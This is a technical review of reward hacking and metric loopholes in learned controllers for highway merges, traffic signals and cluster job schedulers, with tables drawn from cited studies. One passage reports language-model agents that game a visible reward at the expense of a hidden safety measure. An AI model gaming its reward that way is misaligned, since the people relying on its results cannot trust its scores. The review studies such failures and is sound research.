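Stranding recurred when Laidlaw and colleagues trained controllers on average speed at this merge with five random seeds, and the typical result was far worse than human-like driving on the true reward. But they used a single network size, so their runs do not test the effect of size. They also tuned the training settings so that hacking would occur without a safeguard. This was reasonable for testing safeguards, but it means their results are little evidence of how often stranding would arise without such tuning.

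Later researchers have mostly used these environments to test remedies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects a flawed reward using people's judgements about which of two outcomes is better. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a controller to perform well under the worst true reward still consistent with the proxy. Neither paper aims to settle whether larger controllers game their metrics more.

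*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents whose reward depends only on outcomes and imperfectly captures what the designer wants. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent capable enough to maximise such a reward does disastrously, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can even produce good outcomes. The small networks that merged properly are consistent with this pattern.

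However, the proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent finds the best possible policy for its reward, and that describing the designer's wishes well enough would take an impractically large amount of information. At a merge, a few sentences can describe most of what designers want, so they may be able to write a better reward. Marklund and colleagues themselves note that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective.

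Experiments with language models cover a much wider range of sizes, and their results are mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had models move around small grids in which the visible reward differed from a hidden measure of safe behaviour. Further training on the visible reward widened the gap between the two, and increasing model size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did not remove the problem. They attribute this to early competence, meaning that a model quickly finds a behaviour that earns reward and stops exploring before it discovers the safe alternative.

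In two other studies, larger or more capable models gamed less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the hacking rate under one reward fell from 42.6% with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% with 32 billion. A better reward lowered the larger model's rate to 11.9%. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that more capable coding agents hacked rewards less, but that hacking increased on longer tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weaker model graded medical answers from models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models gave better answers, but at all three sizes a panel of stronger models rejected a growing share of the newly credited points, and that share grew at a similar rate.

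These results don't transfer directly to traffic. A language model starts its reinforcement learning with broad knowledge of the tasks people set, and a larger one may find the intended solution more easily. The network at the merge starts with arbitrary weights or, in the runs by Laidlaw and colleagues, with an imitation of human driving. Either way, training gives it no information about what people want beyond the reward. Still, the studies show that a more capable system isn't always more likely to game its reward, so the pattern at the merge is not a general law.

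The closest recent test in a control task is *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which compared two rewards in simulated city driving while increasing the mini-batch, the number of experience samples used for each update of the network's weights, from 256 to 1,024. Larger batches give a less noisy estimate of the direction in which to change the weights. One reward, from the earlier system Roach, summed separate terms for matching a desired speed, position and orientation. The other was based on the share of the route completed, with deductions for infractions. Jaeger and colleagues judged the finished policies by a driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions.

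| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (several added terms) | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

The collapse from 34 to 2 happened because the learner failed to maximise its reward, unlike the drop at the merge, where the large networks maximised theirs too well. With the larger batch, the Roach-trained car got stuck not driving on many routes, which scored well on position and orientation but poorly on speed. Jaeger and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to its policy lowered the reward although much better policies existed.

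Some policies did game the Roach reward in another way. It rewarded the car for standing still at a red light, where the desired speed was zero. Lights in the simulator stayed red for long periods and green for short ones, so these policies learned to wait through the green and collect the reward for the next red. In many training runs, the policies dropped this habit with more training, although the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

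Waiting earns nothing under the route-completion reward because a route can be completed only once. Jaeger and colleagues then increased training with that reward from 10 million samples to 300 million and enlarged the mini-batch further, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64.

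## Traffic signals and the queues their measurements miss

At the simulated merge, the average speed excluded vehicles waiting outside the road. A traffic signal can also miss vehicles already on the road, because its detectors cover only part of it. Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner (2022), in *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View*, explain that designers usually optimise queues or delay at each junction, because optimising a whole network needs sensors everywhere and is often intractable. The designers then judge the result by a network-wide measure such as total travel time, which a simulator can easily supply. When a queue grows past the detectors, the vehicles beyond that point don't add to the number the controller minimises, though the people in them are still waiting.

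### Short lanes and long queues

*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) studies the queues that detectors miss in a simulation of 21 signalled junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. City roads often widen into separate turning lanes just before a junction, and the detectors measure each of these lanes from the stop line back to where it begins, up to a maximum of 200 metres. Of the 158 lanes, 154 are shorter than 200 metres, and the median is 24 metres. The detectors do not count vehicles that stop further back, before the lanes divide. Depending on the controller, 57% to 62% of the total queue length was in these upstream stretches.

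A stopped vehicle takes up about 7.5 metres, so a 24-metre lane holds three. Suppose ten vehicles are waiting on a main road with long measured lanes, and thirty on a side road whose only measured lane is 24 metres long. The detectors count ten and three. Six seconds of green would let three vehicles through on either road. On the main road, this would cut the measured queue to seven. On the side road, three more vehicles would roll forward into the measured lane, and the measured queue would stay at three. A controller that minimises measured queues therefore gains nothing by serving the longer queue.

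Nguyen and colleagues warn that such a controller may favour holding vehicles upstream, where they are not counted. Holding traffic back can be useful, as in perimeter control, which limits entry to a crowded city centre, but this controller has an incentive to do it even when it helps no one. If the side-road queue reaches the edge of the simulated network, it also keeps later vehicles from entering, as at the merge.

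### Two averages of the same traffic

Nguyen and colleagues report two travel times. With S for all vehicles scheduled to depart and A for those the network admits,

network travel time = (1/|A|) · Σ over A of (end − actual entry)

traveler travel time = (1/|S|) · Σ over S of (end − scheduled departure)

where "end" is the vehicle's arrival or the end of the measured hour, whichever comes first. The traveler average includes entry delay, and it charges a vehicle that never gets in for all the time from its scheduled departure to the end of the hour. This is the correction that Veksler and colleagues made to average speed.

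The Ingolstadt tests cover 25 runs with 4,240 scheduled vehicles each and two incidents that block lanes. Fixed-Time gives every green phase 30 seconds. MaxPressure, a hand-written rule, picks the phase with the greatest "pressure", which is the queue on the lanes it would release minus the queue on the lanes those lanes lead into. Five controllers learned their policies by reinforcement learning.

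GNN-MPC, the controller that Nguyen and colleagues propose, uses a neural network that learns to predict how traffic will respond to each choice of green lights. Every ten seconds, a planner compares predicted outcomes over the next minute, chooses a sequence with a low penalty and applies its first step. Engineers wrote the formula for the penalty, which adds up the measured queues, the vehicles stopped upstream and a small term for waiting time. MaxPressure-U adds the upstream count to MaxPressure, and a variant of GNN-MPC leaves it out.

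| Controller | How it chooses | Network travel time (s) | Traveler travel time (s) | Trips completed | Vehicles never admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | Written rule | 227 | 310 | 3,753 | 193 |
| GNN-MPC | Planning with a learned model | 229 | 233 | 3,958 | 12 |
| GNN-MPC without upstream count | Planning with a learned model | 229 | 306 | 3,794 | 174 |
| MaxPressure-U | Written rule | 263 | 268 | 3,840 | 15 |
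| MPLight | Reinforcement learning | 271 | 340 | 3,701 | 162 |
| FMA2C | Reinforcement learning | 288 | 313 | 3,856 | 29 |
| IDQN | Reinforcement learning | 303 | 308 | 3,802 | 20 |
| IPPO | Reinforcement learning | 312 | 323 | 3,799 | 25 |
| Fixed-Time | Fixed schedule | 322 | 333 | 3,808 | 27 |
| CoSLight | Reinforcement learning | 468 | 477 | 3,432 | 44 |

MaxPressure and GNN-MPC are level on network travel time, but MaxPressure is 77 seconds slower on traveler travel time and completes 205 fewer trips. Multiplying each average by the number of vehicles it covers shows that vehicles spent a total of roughly 109 hours waiting outside the network under MaxPressure, against about 6 hours under GNN-MPC. The network average leaves out all of that waiting and, as at the merge, is lowered by the lighter traffic inside.

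MPLight has the best network time of the five reinforcement-learning controllers, but on traveler time it ranks behind three of them and Fixed-Time. Its reward is pressure, which MaxPressure also uses. The other four reinforcement-learning controllers left only 20 to 44 vehicles outside the network with the same short detector range, so limited detection alone does not force a controller to keep traffic out.

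Training conditions also mattered. Nguyen and colleagues trained each reinforcement-learning method once with incidents and once without, and kept the version with the better traveler time. In the runs used for this choice, CoSLight left an average of 320 vehicles outside after training without incidents, and 27 after training with them. The two versions of FMA2C differed by only one second in network time but by 30 seconds in traveler time. Each method was trained only once per condition, so the difference could be due to chance in training, but a researcher who looked only at network time would have had no reason to choose one version of FMA2C over the other.

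The same team also tested a grid of 16 junctions where every lane is longer than the detectors' reach. Every vehicle entered the grid under every controller, and the two averages never differed by more than 0.2 seconds. This is consistent with the short-lane explanation, but the grid also has a different layout and less traffic, which could also account for the result.

### What counting the upstream queue changed

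With the upstream count, GNN-MPC admitted 161 more vehicles per run and completed 163 more trips. Average traveler time fell by 73 seconds, and average network time changed by a tenth of a second. With the same count, MaxPressure admitted 178 more vehicles but completed only 87 more trips, and 94 more vehicles were still on the road at the end. Its average traveler time fell by 41 seconds while its average network time rose by 36, so whether the count helped MaxPressure depends on which average is used.

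Besides having the count in its objective, the controller needed a model that could predict how its choices would affect that count. In nine of the runs, Nguyen and colleagues kept the planner, the measurements and the cost but replaced the learned model with a conventional formula for how queues fill and empty. This version left 139 more vehicles outside than GNN-MPC did, almost as many as the 168 left by the variant without the count. The formula's prediction of the upstream queue barely changed with the choice of green lights. In more than half of the situations they tested, it was identical for every option, so the count could not influence the controller's choice.

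These results show that many vehicles stayed outside, and that counting the upstream queue let them in when the model could predict the effect of the lights. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the measured cost for the planner without the count, so the results do not show whether it lowered that cost by holding vehicles back. MaxPressure left slightly more vehicles outside, even though it follows a fixed rule and cannot adapt to exploit a metric. Ignoring a queue that was not detected is enough to explain both cases. The MPLight results also show that vehicles were kept out and that the policy had a possible incentive to do this, but not that it earned more reward as a result.

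The effect was also very local. A single approach road accounted for the whole difference in traveler time between GNN-MPC and MaxPressure, and for nearly all of the difference between GNN-MPC and the variant without the upstream count. Among the other approaches, those that GNN-MPC served worse than MaxPressure did outnumbered those it served better. The amount of traffic that a short detector range shuts out elsewhere will depend on whether a busy entrance has short lanes.

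### Unfinished trips

Average travel time can also miss vehicles that did enter, if it counts only completed trips. Suppose a signal serves 100 vehicles with a mean trip of 110 seconds. If it instead never gives a green light to a side road with ten of them, the other 90 might finish in 100 seconds each, and the completed-trip average falls to 100 seconds. If the ten have been waiting for 30 minutes when the simulation ends, the average over all 100 vehicles is 270 seconds and still rising.

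Such an average could omit a lot of traffic. At the end of the hour, 726 vehicles were still in the Ingolstadt network under CoSLight, and they had waited an average of nearly 11 minutes. Under GNN-MPC, 219 vehicles remained, with an average wait of about three and a half minutes.

Nguyen and colleagues remove most of this advantage by including unfinished trips up to the end of the hour. But a vehicle due in the last few minutes can add only a few minutes of delay, however long the signal holds it up. So they repeated the comparison without vehicles due in the last four minutes, and GNN-MPC's lead over the other controllers grew by 5% to 7%.

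Azfar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem in training by running each episode until every vehicle has finished its route. None of these studies trained a controller on a completed-trip average, so none has shown a controller exploiting the incentive this gap creates.

### Waiting times that return to zero

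SUMO measures a vehicle's waiting time as the time its speed has stayed below 0.1 metres per second, and resets it to zero when the vehicle moves faster. A car that stands for 90 seconds, rolls forward one length and stands for another 90 never shows more than 90 seconds of waiting. A controller rewarded for keeping this number low could improve its score with short greens that move a long queue forward without clearing it.

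SUMO also records an accumulated waiting time, which such movements do not reset. By default it covers only the last 100 seconds, according to SUMO's manual page, Eclipse's *A microscopic, multi-modal traffic simulation*, so the figure stops rising once a vehicle has stood for that long. A controller that minimises the total can therefore score better by leaving one vehicle waiting for ten minutes than by making two wait 100 seconds each.

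Nguyen and colleagues close the reset loophole in their lane queues by counting a vehicle from its first stop until it leaves the measured lane, even if it moves in between. They tested MaxPressure-U with this count and with one that included only vehicles standing still at that moment. The version with the second count completed 37 more trips, and its traveler time was ten seconds shorter. A measure can therefore have this loophole and still guide a controller well, at least when the controller follows a fixed rule and cannot learn to exploit it. No experiment in these studies shows a learned signal controller nudging queues to reset their counters.

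### Vehicles that the simulator removes

By default, SUMO treats a vehicle that has stood at the front of a queue for 300 seconds as gridlocked and "teleports" it. SUMO places the vehicle on the next stretch of its route if there is room. Otherwise it holds the vehicle outside the network, moves it along the route virtually, and tries to reinsert it further on. Some output files omit vehicles while they are teleporting. An optional setting deletes stuck vehicles altogether.

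Erdmann (2021), in *Changing the re-insertion point of teleport*, a reply on SUMO's mailing list, explains that teleports stand in for drivers' skill at getting around obstructions, and warns that relying on them will probably skew results. Teleports can shorten a queue even if the signal controller never gives it a green light. The gain is small with the default limit, because after each removal the next vehicle rolls up to the line, which resets its counter. A neglected lane therefore loses about one vehicle every five minutes, or 12 an hour, while a lane with continuous green can pass about 1,900 an hour.

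Shortening SUMO's limit on waiting time makes it more rewarding for a controller to neglect a lane. With a limit of 30 seconds, a lane on permanent red would lose vehicles up to ten times as fast as with a limit of 300 seconds. In July 2025, a user who had shortened the limit to clear deadlocks complained that vehicles waiting at traffic lights were disappearing too. A reply signed Mirko confirmed that SUMO has no option to ignore waiting caused by the lights.

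Nguyen and colleagues kept the 300-second teleport rule but counted the full travel time of teleported vehicles. They point out that teleporting clears congestion the controller caused, and so tends to favour controllers with many teleports. On the grid, in the scenario with the most severe incidents, SUMO teleported an average of 117 of 1,473 vehicles under IDQN, 42 under MaxPressure and 2 under GNN-MPC. IDQN also had the longest traveler time there, at 573 seconds. It had trained without incidents, so the teleports more likely came from congestion it had never learned to handle than from a learned strategy of provoking them.

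### A junction where rewarding speed worked

Average speed, the metric that led to exclusion and stranding at merges, worked very well as a reward at a junction. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) used a simulation of a real four-armed junction in Greater Manchester, where the controller gave green to either the main road or the side roads. The researchers trained ten controllers with each reward and compared the best of each ten by the average time vehicles spent stopped. The busiest of the three traffic levels slightly exceeded the junction's capacity.

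| Reward or reference controller | Waiting at 1,714 vehicles/hour (s) | At 2,117 (s) | At 2,400 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed × estimated demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in stopped time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Standard vehicle-actuated signal | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

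The published figures for the queue-length reward are identical to those for another reward, lost time adjusted for demand, at every level. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the queue row is less certain than the others.

Because of the road geometry, keeping vehicles out probably didn't improve the average speed. At the merge, one automated car could close the entrance by driving slowly for a few seconds. A traffic light can keep vehicles out only by filling the approach with stopped ones, which count as zero speed while they wait. Suppose twelve vehicles are moving through the measured area at 10 metres per second. If the approach has 100 metres of measured lane, thirteen stopped vehicles fill it and pull the average down to 4.8 metres per second. With only 24 metres, three fill it and the average is still 8. Keeping vehicles out therefore lowers the average more on long measured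 approaches than on short ones like those in Ingolstadt.

Traffic at the lower two levels was also light enough for the junction to serve everyone, so turning vehicles away would have gained little. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues chose the best of ten runs by waiting time, which would have tended to rule out a run that had learned to hold a long queue, whereas Cui and colleagues chose by the training reward.

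The waiting-time metric may also leave out some vehicles. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues report it for "all vehicles" but do not state whether that includes vehicles still waiting to enter the simulation, and they give no count of those. Average waits below ten seconds make a long hidden queue unlikely at the lower two levels, but one is harder to rule out at the highest.

The controllers trained on stopped time did worse on stopped time than those trained on speed. Like the outflow-trained controller on I-696, they failed to learn their task and were not gaming it. The reward for the change in stopped time supports that reading. If Wₜ is the stopped time at decision t, its discounted total is

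Σ γᵗ⁻¹(Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ) = W₀ − (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ⁻¹Wₜ

This reward is the same as penalising stopped time directly, apart from a constant and a scale factor, so the two should rank policies identically. Yet at medium demand they produced waits of 16.6 and 11.9 seconds.

Rewarding throughput did worst by far, although rewarding outflow had worked best at the merge. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues do not explain why, but the timing of the reward makes gaming possible. Extending a green takes 0.6 seconds, while switching takes much longer because it includes a transition and a minimum green. The reward counts all vehicles that pass between decisions, and the discount factor of γ = 0.8 applies once per decision, regardless of its length.

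Suppose that one vehicle passes every two seconds of green, and that a switch takes 15 seconds, of which eight are green. Each extension then gives a reward of 0.3, and each switch gives 4. Extending forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5, while switching forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. But extending lets 30 vehicles through per minute, and switching lets through only 16. A controller could therefore raise its return by changing the lights too often. This is only a possible explanation, because the study does not report how often the controllers switched.

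### When a shorter queue means a shorter journey

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, argue that a designer who wants short journeys can simply penalise queue length. Their proof considers N vehicles, the first of which arrives at time 0 and the last of which leaves at time τ. A queue of five vehicles for one second contains five vehicle-seconds of waiting. Adding up the queues over every second therefore gives the total waiting time, and

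average travel time = τ·q̄/N + l/μ

where q̄ is the average total queue, l the length of the road and μ the speed of an unobstructed vehicle. Only the first term depends on the lights, so less queueing means shorter journeys.

The argument assumes that the set of vehicles is fixed, that every waiting vehicle is in a counted queue, and that every vehicle is either stopped or moving at full speed. It also uses a discount factor of 1. Short detectors break the second assumption. The sum of measured queues then includes only the waiting within the detectors' reach, and a controller can lower it by moving the waiting elsewhere.

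Zheng and colleagues also treat τ, the time until the last vehicle leaves, as a constant, but the lights can change it. If ten vehicles each wait 60 seconds and all leave after a minute, the average queue is 10. If nine wait 30 seconds each and the tenth is stranded for 1,000, the average queue over those 1,000 seconds is about 1.3, but the mean wait has more than doubled to 127 seconds. Their controller minimises the total queue, which does not have this flaw, but a designer who reports the average queue instead can mistake stranding a vehicle for an improvement.

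In experiments with steady traffic at one junction, the average travel time was 31.7 seconds with the queue reward, 37.3 with the waiting-time reward, and 105.6 with the delay reward. The approaches were 300 metres long and the queue reward covered all lanes, so most of the assumptions roughly held.

The queue reward worked much less well for Azfar and colleagues, who trained controllers for 12 signals in a simulated town. Rewards for average speed and for pressure clearly improved traffic across the network during training. With the queue reward, waiting at the junction they plotted fell only slightly, probably because the queue measurement saturated. The downtown signals are 40 to 70 metres apart, so a lane between two of them holds five to nine vehicles, and they set the traffic to cause congestion. Once the lanes are full, the measured queue stays near its maximum whichever light is green,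 so the reward is almost the same for good and bad choices.

The controller was not gaming its metric, because waiting hardly changed on the lanes where queues were counted. By the calculation that Zheng and colleagues use, a controller that had shortened those queues would also have cut the waiting there.

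## Job schedulers and the tasks left out of the average

A job scheduler decides which waiting programs a shared computing cluster runs next. Jobs queue for processors much as cars queue for a green light, and a scheduler's score can miss some of the waiting in similar ways. But jobs vary far more than cars do, from those that need one processor for a few seconds to those that need thousands for a day. The metric therefore determines how much a long job's wait counts compared with a short one's.

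### Completion time and slowdown

A job's completion time is the time from its arrival until it finishes, including any wait. Its slowdown is the completion time divided by the time the job needs to run:

slowdown = C / T = (waiting time + T) / T

A job that starts at once has a slowdown of 1. *On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents* (Cunha and Chaimowicz, 2021) gives an example with three jobs that arrive together at a cluster with two processors. The jobs run for two, three and four steps, and each uses one processor, so one has to wait.

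| Job that waits | Completion times of the 2-, 3- and 4-step jobs | Mean completion time | Mean slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4-step job, for two steps | 2, 3, 6 | 3.67 | 1.17 |
| The 2-step job, for three steps | 5, 3, 4 | 4.00 | 1.50 |

Making the short job wait raises mean completion time by 9% and mean slowdown by 29%. Each step of waiting adds 1/T to the slowdown of a job that takes T steps, so it adds twice as much for the two-step job as for the four-step job, and would add only 0.01 for a hundred-step job.

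Very short jobs can dominate this measure. A one-second job that waits 99 seconds has a slowdown of 100, while a 100-second job with the same wait has a slowdown of about 2. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *RLScheduler*, therefore use bounded slowdown, which treats any job shorter than ten seconds as if it ran for ten:

bounded slowdown = max( (waiting time + T) / max(T, 10), 1 )

This reduces the one-second job's figure from 100 to 10. But the same wait still adds 60 times as much to a ten-minute job's figure as to a ten-hour job's.

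### A charge for every unfinished job

DeepRM, an early scheduler trained by deep reinforcement learning, set the pattern for many later ones. Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with this reward at each step:

reward = −Σ 1/Tⱼ, over all jobs j in the system

A job incurs a penalty of 1/Tⱼ at each step it spends in the system, so over Cⱼ steps its penalties add up to Cⱼ/Tⱼ, which is its slowdown. With a discount factor of 1, the return is therefore minus the total slowdown. In the better of the two schedules above, the slowdowns are 2/2, 3/3 and 6/4, which add up to 3.5, or three times the mean of 1.17. To train for completion time instead, Mao and colleagues use a penalty of 1 per unfinished job per step.

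DeepRM sees the details of only the first ten waiting jobs. The others form a backlog, and the network receives only their number. A job's slowdown therefore has three parts:

slowdown = 1 + (steps in the visible window)/T + (steps in the backlog)/T

The 1 is the job's total penalty for the time it spends running. If every job eventually finishes, leaving out this penalty lowers every policy's total by the number of jobs, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Leaving out the penalty for time in the backlog does change the ranking, because that time depends on the scheduler. Mao and colleagues penalize backlog time too, although they note that this makes learning harder in theory, since the reward then depends on jobs whose details are not in the network's input.

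Chen, Xu and Wu (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Resource Multi-Machine Job Scheduling*, weight the penalties for running, queued and backlogged jobs separately. They note that the penalties add up to total slowdown when all the weights are 1. In one experiment they doubled the weight for queued jobs, so a step in the backlog was penalized half as much as a step in the queue. Average slowdown did not improve, though training converged slightly faster.

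The printed formula divides each weight by the sum of the jobs' running times, probably by mistake. Software that followed it literally would apply a penalty of 1/2 when a two-step job was waiting alone but only 1/12 once a ten-step job joined it, so the longer queue would receive a smaller penalty.

RLScheduler gives a reward of zero until it has scheduled a whole sequence of jobs, and then computes the metric over all of them. This way, no job in the sequence can be left out, and there is no need to decide which jobs count toward the reward at each step. However, the single late reward makes learning harder.

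### Jobs outside the window

Cunha and Chaimowicz tested a "reduced" reward that applies a penalty of 1/T only for the waiting jobs in the visible window. They reasoned that the scheduler can directly influence only these jobs, so penalizing it for the others just adds noise. But the scheduler also influences the backlog indirectly, because a backlogged job can enter the window only when another job leaves it.

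The window holds the earliest arrivals, so the scheduler controls only which jobs leave it. If it keeps starting short jobs and passing over long ones, the long ones fill the window, and every later job goes into the backlog. Ten waiting jobs of 15 steps each incur a total penalty of 0.67 per step, no matter how many short jobs are in the backlog.

A small invented example shows that a scheduler could benefit from this. A cluster runs one job at a time, and its window has one slot. A ten-step job occupies the slot, and twenty one-step jobs wait in the backlog. One scheduler starts no jobs during the 100-step episode. Another runs them all in order and finishes after 30 steps.

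| Charge over the episode | Starts nothing | Runs every job |
|---|---|---|
| Window only | 10 | 29 |
| All jobs in the system | 2,010 | 411 |

When the penalty counts only jobs in the window, the idle scheduler is penalized 0.1 per step for the long job. The working scheduler is penalized 10 for the first short job, which waits in the slot while the long job runs, then 1 for each of the other 19 short jobs as they pass through. Idling therefore scores almost three times better than working, but it scores almost five times worse when the penalty counts every job.

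This incentive follows from the formula, but the experiments do not show a scheduler acting on it. Cunha and Chaimowicz combined the reduced reward with another change that may have removed the incentive. Their software called the scheduler, and recorded rewards, only when some waiting job could start. If the steps in between carried no penalty, running every job in the example would give a total penalty of zero, while starting nothing would still give a penalty of 10, so the reward would no longer favor staying idle. But every order of service that never leaves a startable job waiting would also have a penalty of zero, so the reward would not favor running short jobs first.

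They compared the combined version's average slowdown with that of the original DeepRM design in ten scenarios. The combined version, which also used a more compact description of the jobs, was significantly better in five and significantly worse in one. About 30 jobs arrived in each 100-step episode and the window held ten, so the loophole would have mattered only when more than ten jobs were waiting at once. The experiments did not measure how often that happened or how long backlogged jobs waited.

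### Holding back long jobs

DeepRM's reward includes a penalty for every job, but the scheduler still learned to make long jobs wait. In the simulated workload, 80% of jobs were short, running for one to three steps, and the rest were long, running for ten to fifteen. Mao and colleagues examined a case where jobs arrived at 110% of the cluster's capacity. In 23.4% of steps, DeepRM left a job waiting although there was room to run it, and more than 99% of these withheld jobs were long. This kept space free for short jobs that had not arrived yet. Short jobs had a much lower slowdown under DeepRM than under Tetris*, the best of the hand-written rules, while long jobs had a higher one.

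One test, with the load at 130% of capacity, compared two versions of DeepRM with three hand-written rules. Two of the rules were Packer, which favours jobs that fit the free resources well, and Tetris*, which also favours short jobs.

| Scheduler | Average slowdown | Average completion time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM trained for slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM trained for completion time | 4.16 | 15.08 |
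| Tetris* | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |
| Packer | 12.46 | 27.98 |

The version trained to minimize slowdown had by far the lowest slowdown, but its jobs took longer to finish on average than under the simple rule of running the shortest job first. Only a fifth of the jobs were long, but those accounted for about 60% of the running time.

Whether to hold back a long job can depend entirely on which of these two averages the designer chose. Suppose a cluster runs one job at a time, nine one-step jobs arrive in every ten steps, and a ten-step job is waiting. If the scheduler starts the long job, nine short ones queue up behind it. With only one spare step in ten, that queue takes another 90 steps to clear. The short jobs wait about 450 steps in total, which adds 450 to the total slowdown. Holding the long job back adds only 0.1 per step. If new jobs stop arriving after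 1,000 steps, the scheduler can hold the long job until then and add only 100. The same delay adds 1,000 to total completion time, compared with about 450 for starting the long job early, so under that measure starting early is better.

DeepRM's behaviour is hard to call gaming. It left no job out of the count, and the metric it optimised, slowdown, was also its stated objective, whereas speed was only a proxy for short commutes at the merge that Pan and colleagues studied. Mao and colleagues chose slowdown deliberately, because they considered mean completion time biased towards large jobs. They describe holding back long jobs as the optimal strategy under heavy load, and report it as the source of DeepRM's advantage. DeepRM optimised its metric correctly, but the metric allows starvation, in which a job waits indefinitely while others go ahead of it.

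The same behaviour would count as stranding on a cluster whose operators want every job to finish within a reasonable time. Many supercomputing centres give large jobs priority, because small jobs could run elsewhere and long waits discourage people from submitting large ones. DeepRM's training could not show how bad the starvation might get on a real cluster, where new short jobs keep coming, because in training new jobs stopped arriving and each episode continued until every job had finished.

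Hand-written schedulers also starve jobs when they favour short ones. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) counts a job as starved if it waits more than 30 minutes for a graphics processor. Running the shortest job first starved 156 jobs, while ageing, which raises a job's priority after a long wait, starved 12. Running jobs strictly in order of arrival gave the most even waits but used 45% of the processors' capacity, compared with 67% for shortest job first.

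Ageing does not always guarantee that a job will run. *OAK* (2026), a scheduler for machine-learning jobs, raises a job's priority exponentially with waiting time, up to a fixed maximum. The paper calls this a soft guard because it does not prove that a job that keeps failing and restarting will eventually succeed.

An average can improve greatly while the longest wait gets worse. In one comparison, *Duration-Informed Workload Scheduler* (2026) reports that mean slowdown fell from 45.9 under a standard scheduler to 2.3, while the maximum wait grew by almost 35%. But optimising an average does not always harm large jobs. *MARS* (2026), which searches possible schedules to reduce the average wait, sometimes leaves processors idle until there is enough room for a large job. It substantially shortened the median wait for the two largest classes of job.

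### Large jobs that waited 170 days

The most extreme starvation reported for a learned scheduler comes from a simulation of Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Deep Reinforcement Agent for Scheduling in HPC*, Fan, Lan and colleagues (2021) replayed 21 months of Theta's job records under several schedulers, including two versions of their own learned scheduler, DRAS, and Decima-PG, which they adapted from an earlier learned scheduler.

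| Scheduler | Reserves processors for large jobs? | Longest wait (days) |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Yes | 13 |
| DRAS, two versions | Yes | 16 and 20 |
| Bin packing (largest job that fits) | No | 95 |
| Random choice among jobs that fit | No | 170 |
| Decima-PG | No | 170 |

A job that needs 4,000 of Theta's 4,360 available nodes can start only when nearly the whole machine is free. If the scheduler gives each free node to smaller jobs right away, the large job may wait for months. A reservation sets a start time for the large job and holds nodes for it. Until then, the scheduler uses idle nodes to run small jobs that will finish before the large one starts, which is called backfilling.

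Choosing jobs at random produced the same longest wait as Decima-PG, so a learned strategy isn't needed to explain the starvation. The reward for Theta even favoured starting jobs that were large or had waited a long time. If Decima-PG also learned from that reward, as a comparison of the schedulers' total rewards suggests, starving large jobs did not improve its score. Fan and colleagues attribute the starvation to the lack of reservations. DRAS had nearly the same longest wait as first come, first served, because its designers let it reserve nodes.

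*A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs* (2024) puts some of this protection into the reward. Its scheduler may choose any job for backfilling, but receives a large negative reward if that job delays the one due to run next.

For another supercomputer, Cori, Fan and colleagues used a reward that does contain a loophole:

reward = −(Σ 1/tⱼ) / c

Here c is the number of waiting jobs. If tⱼ is a job's estimated running time, as in DeepRM's reward, this is an average penalty per waiting job, and a scheduler can improve it by keeping long jobs in the queue. When one one-hour job is waiting, the reward is −1. If nine ten-hour jobs are also waiting, the reward rises to −1.9/10, or −0.19. Starting the nine long jobs would lower it back to −1. Dividing by c causes the problem, as dividing by the number of vehicles does with average speed.

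Elsewhere in the paper, t stands for the time a job has already waited. If it meant that here, the reward would be even worse, because the penalty for each job would shrink the longer the job waited. DRAS still performed well on Cori overall, including on average and maximum waits, so there is no sign that it exploited either version of the loophole. Its reservations may have protected large jobs regardless of the reward.

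### Rejected tasks

A system that can refuse work can improve its average response time by rejecting slow requests. Suppose nine requests take 1 second each and a tenth takes 21, for a mean of 3 seconds. If the system rejects the tenth request and averages only those it accepted, the mean falls to 1 second. Counting the rejected request as a 30-second wait would raise the mean to 3.9 seconds.

Rejecting work can also be the right choice. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, study a person who judges camera images and has 30 seconds for ten of them. The chance of a correct judgement after t seconds is

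f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − t))

It stays low for the first few seconds, reaches one half at five seconds, and then levels off. The aim is to get as many right as possible in total.

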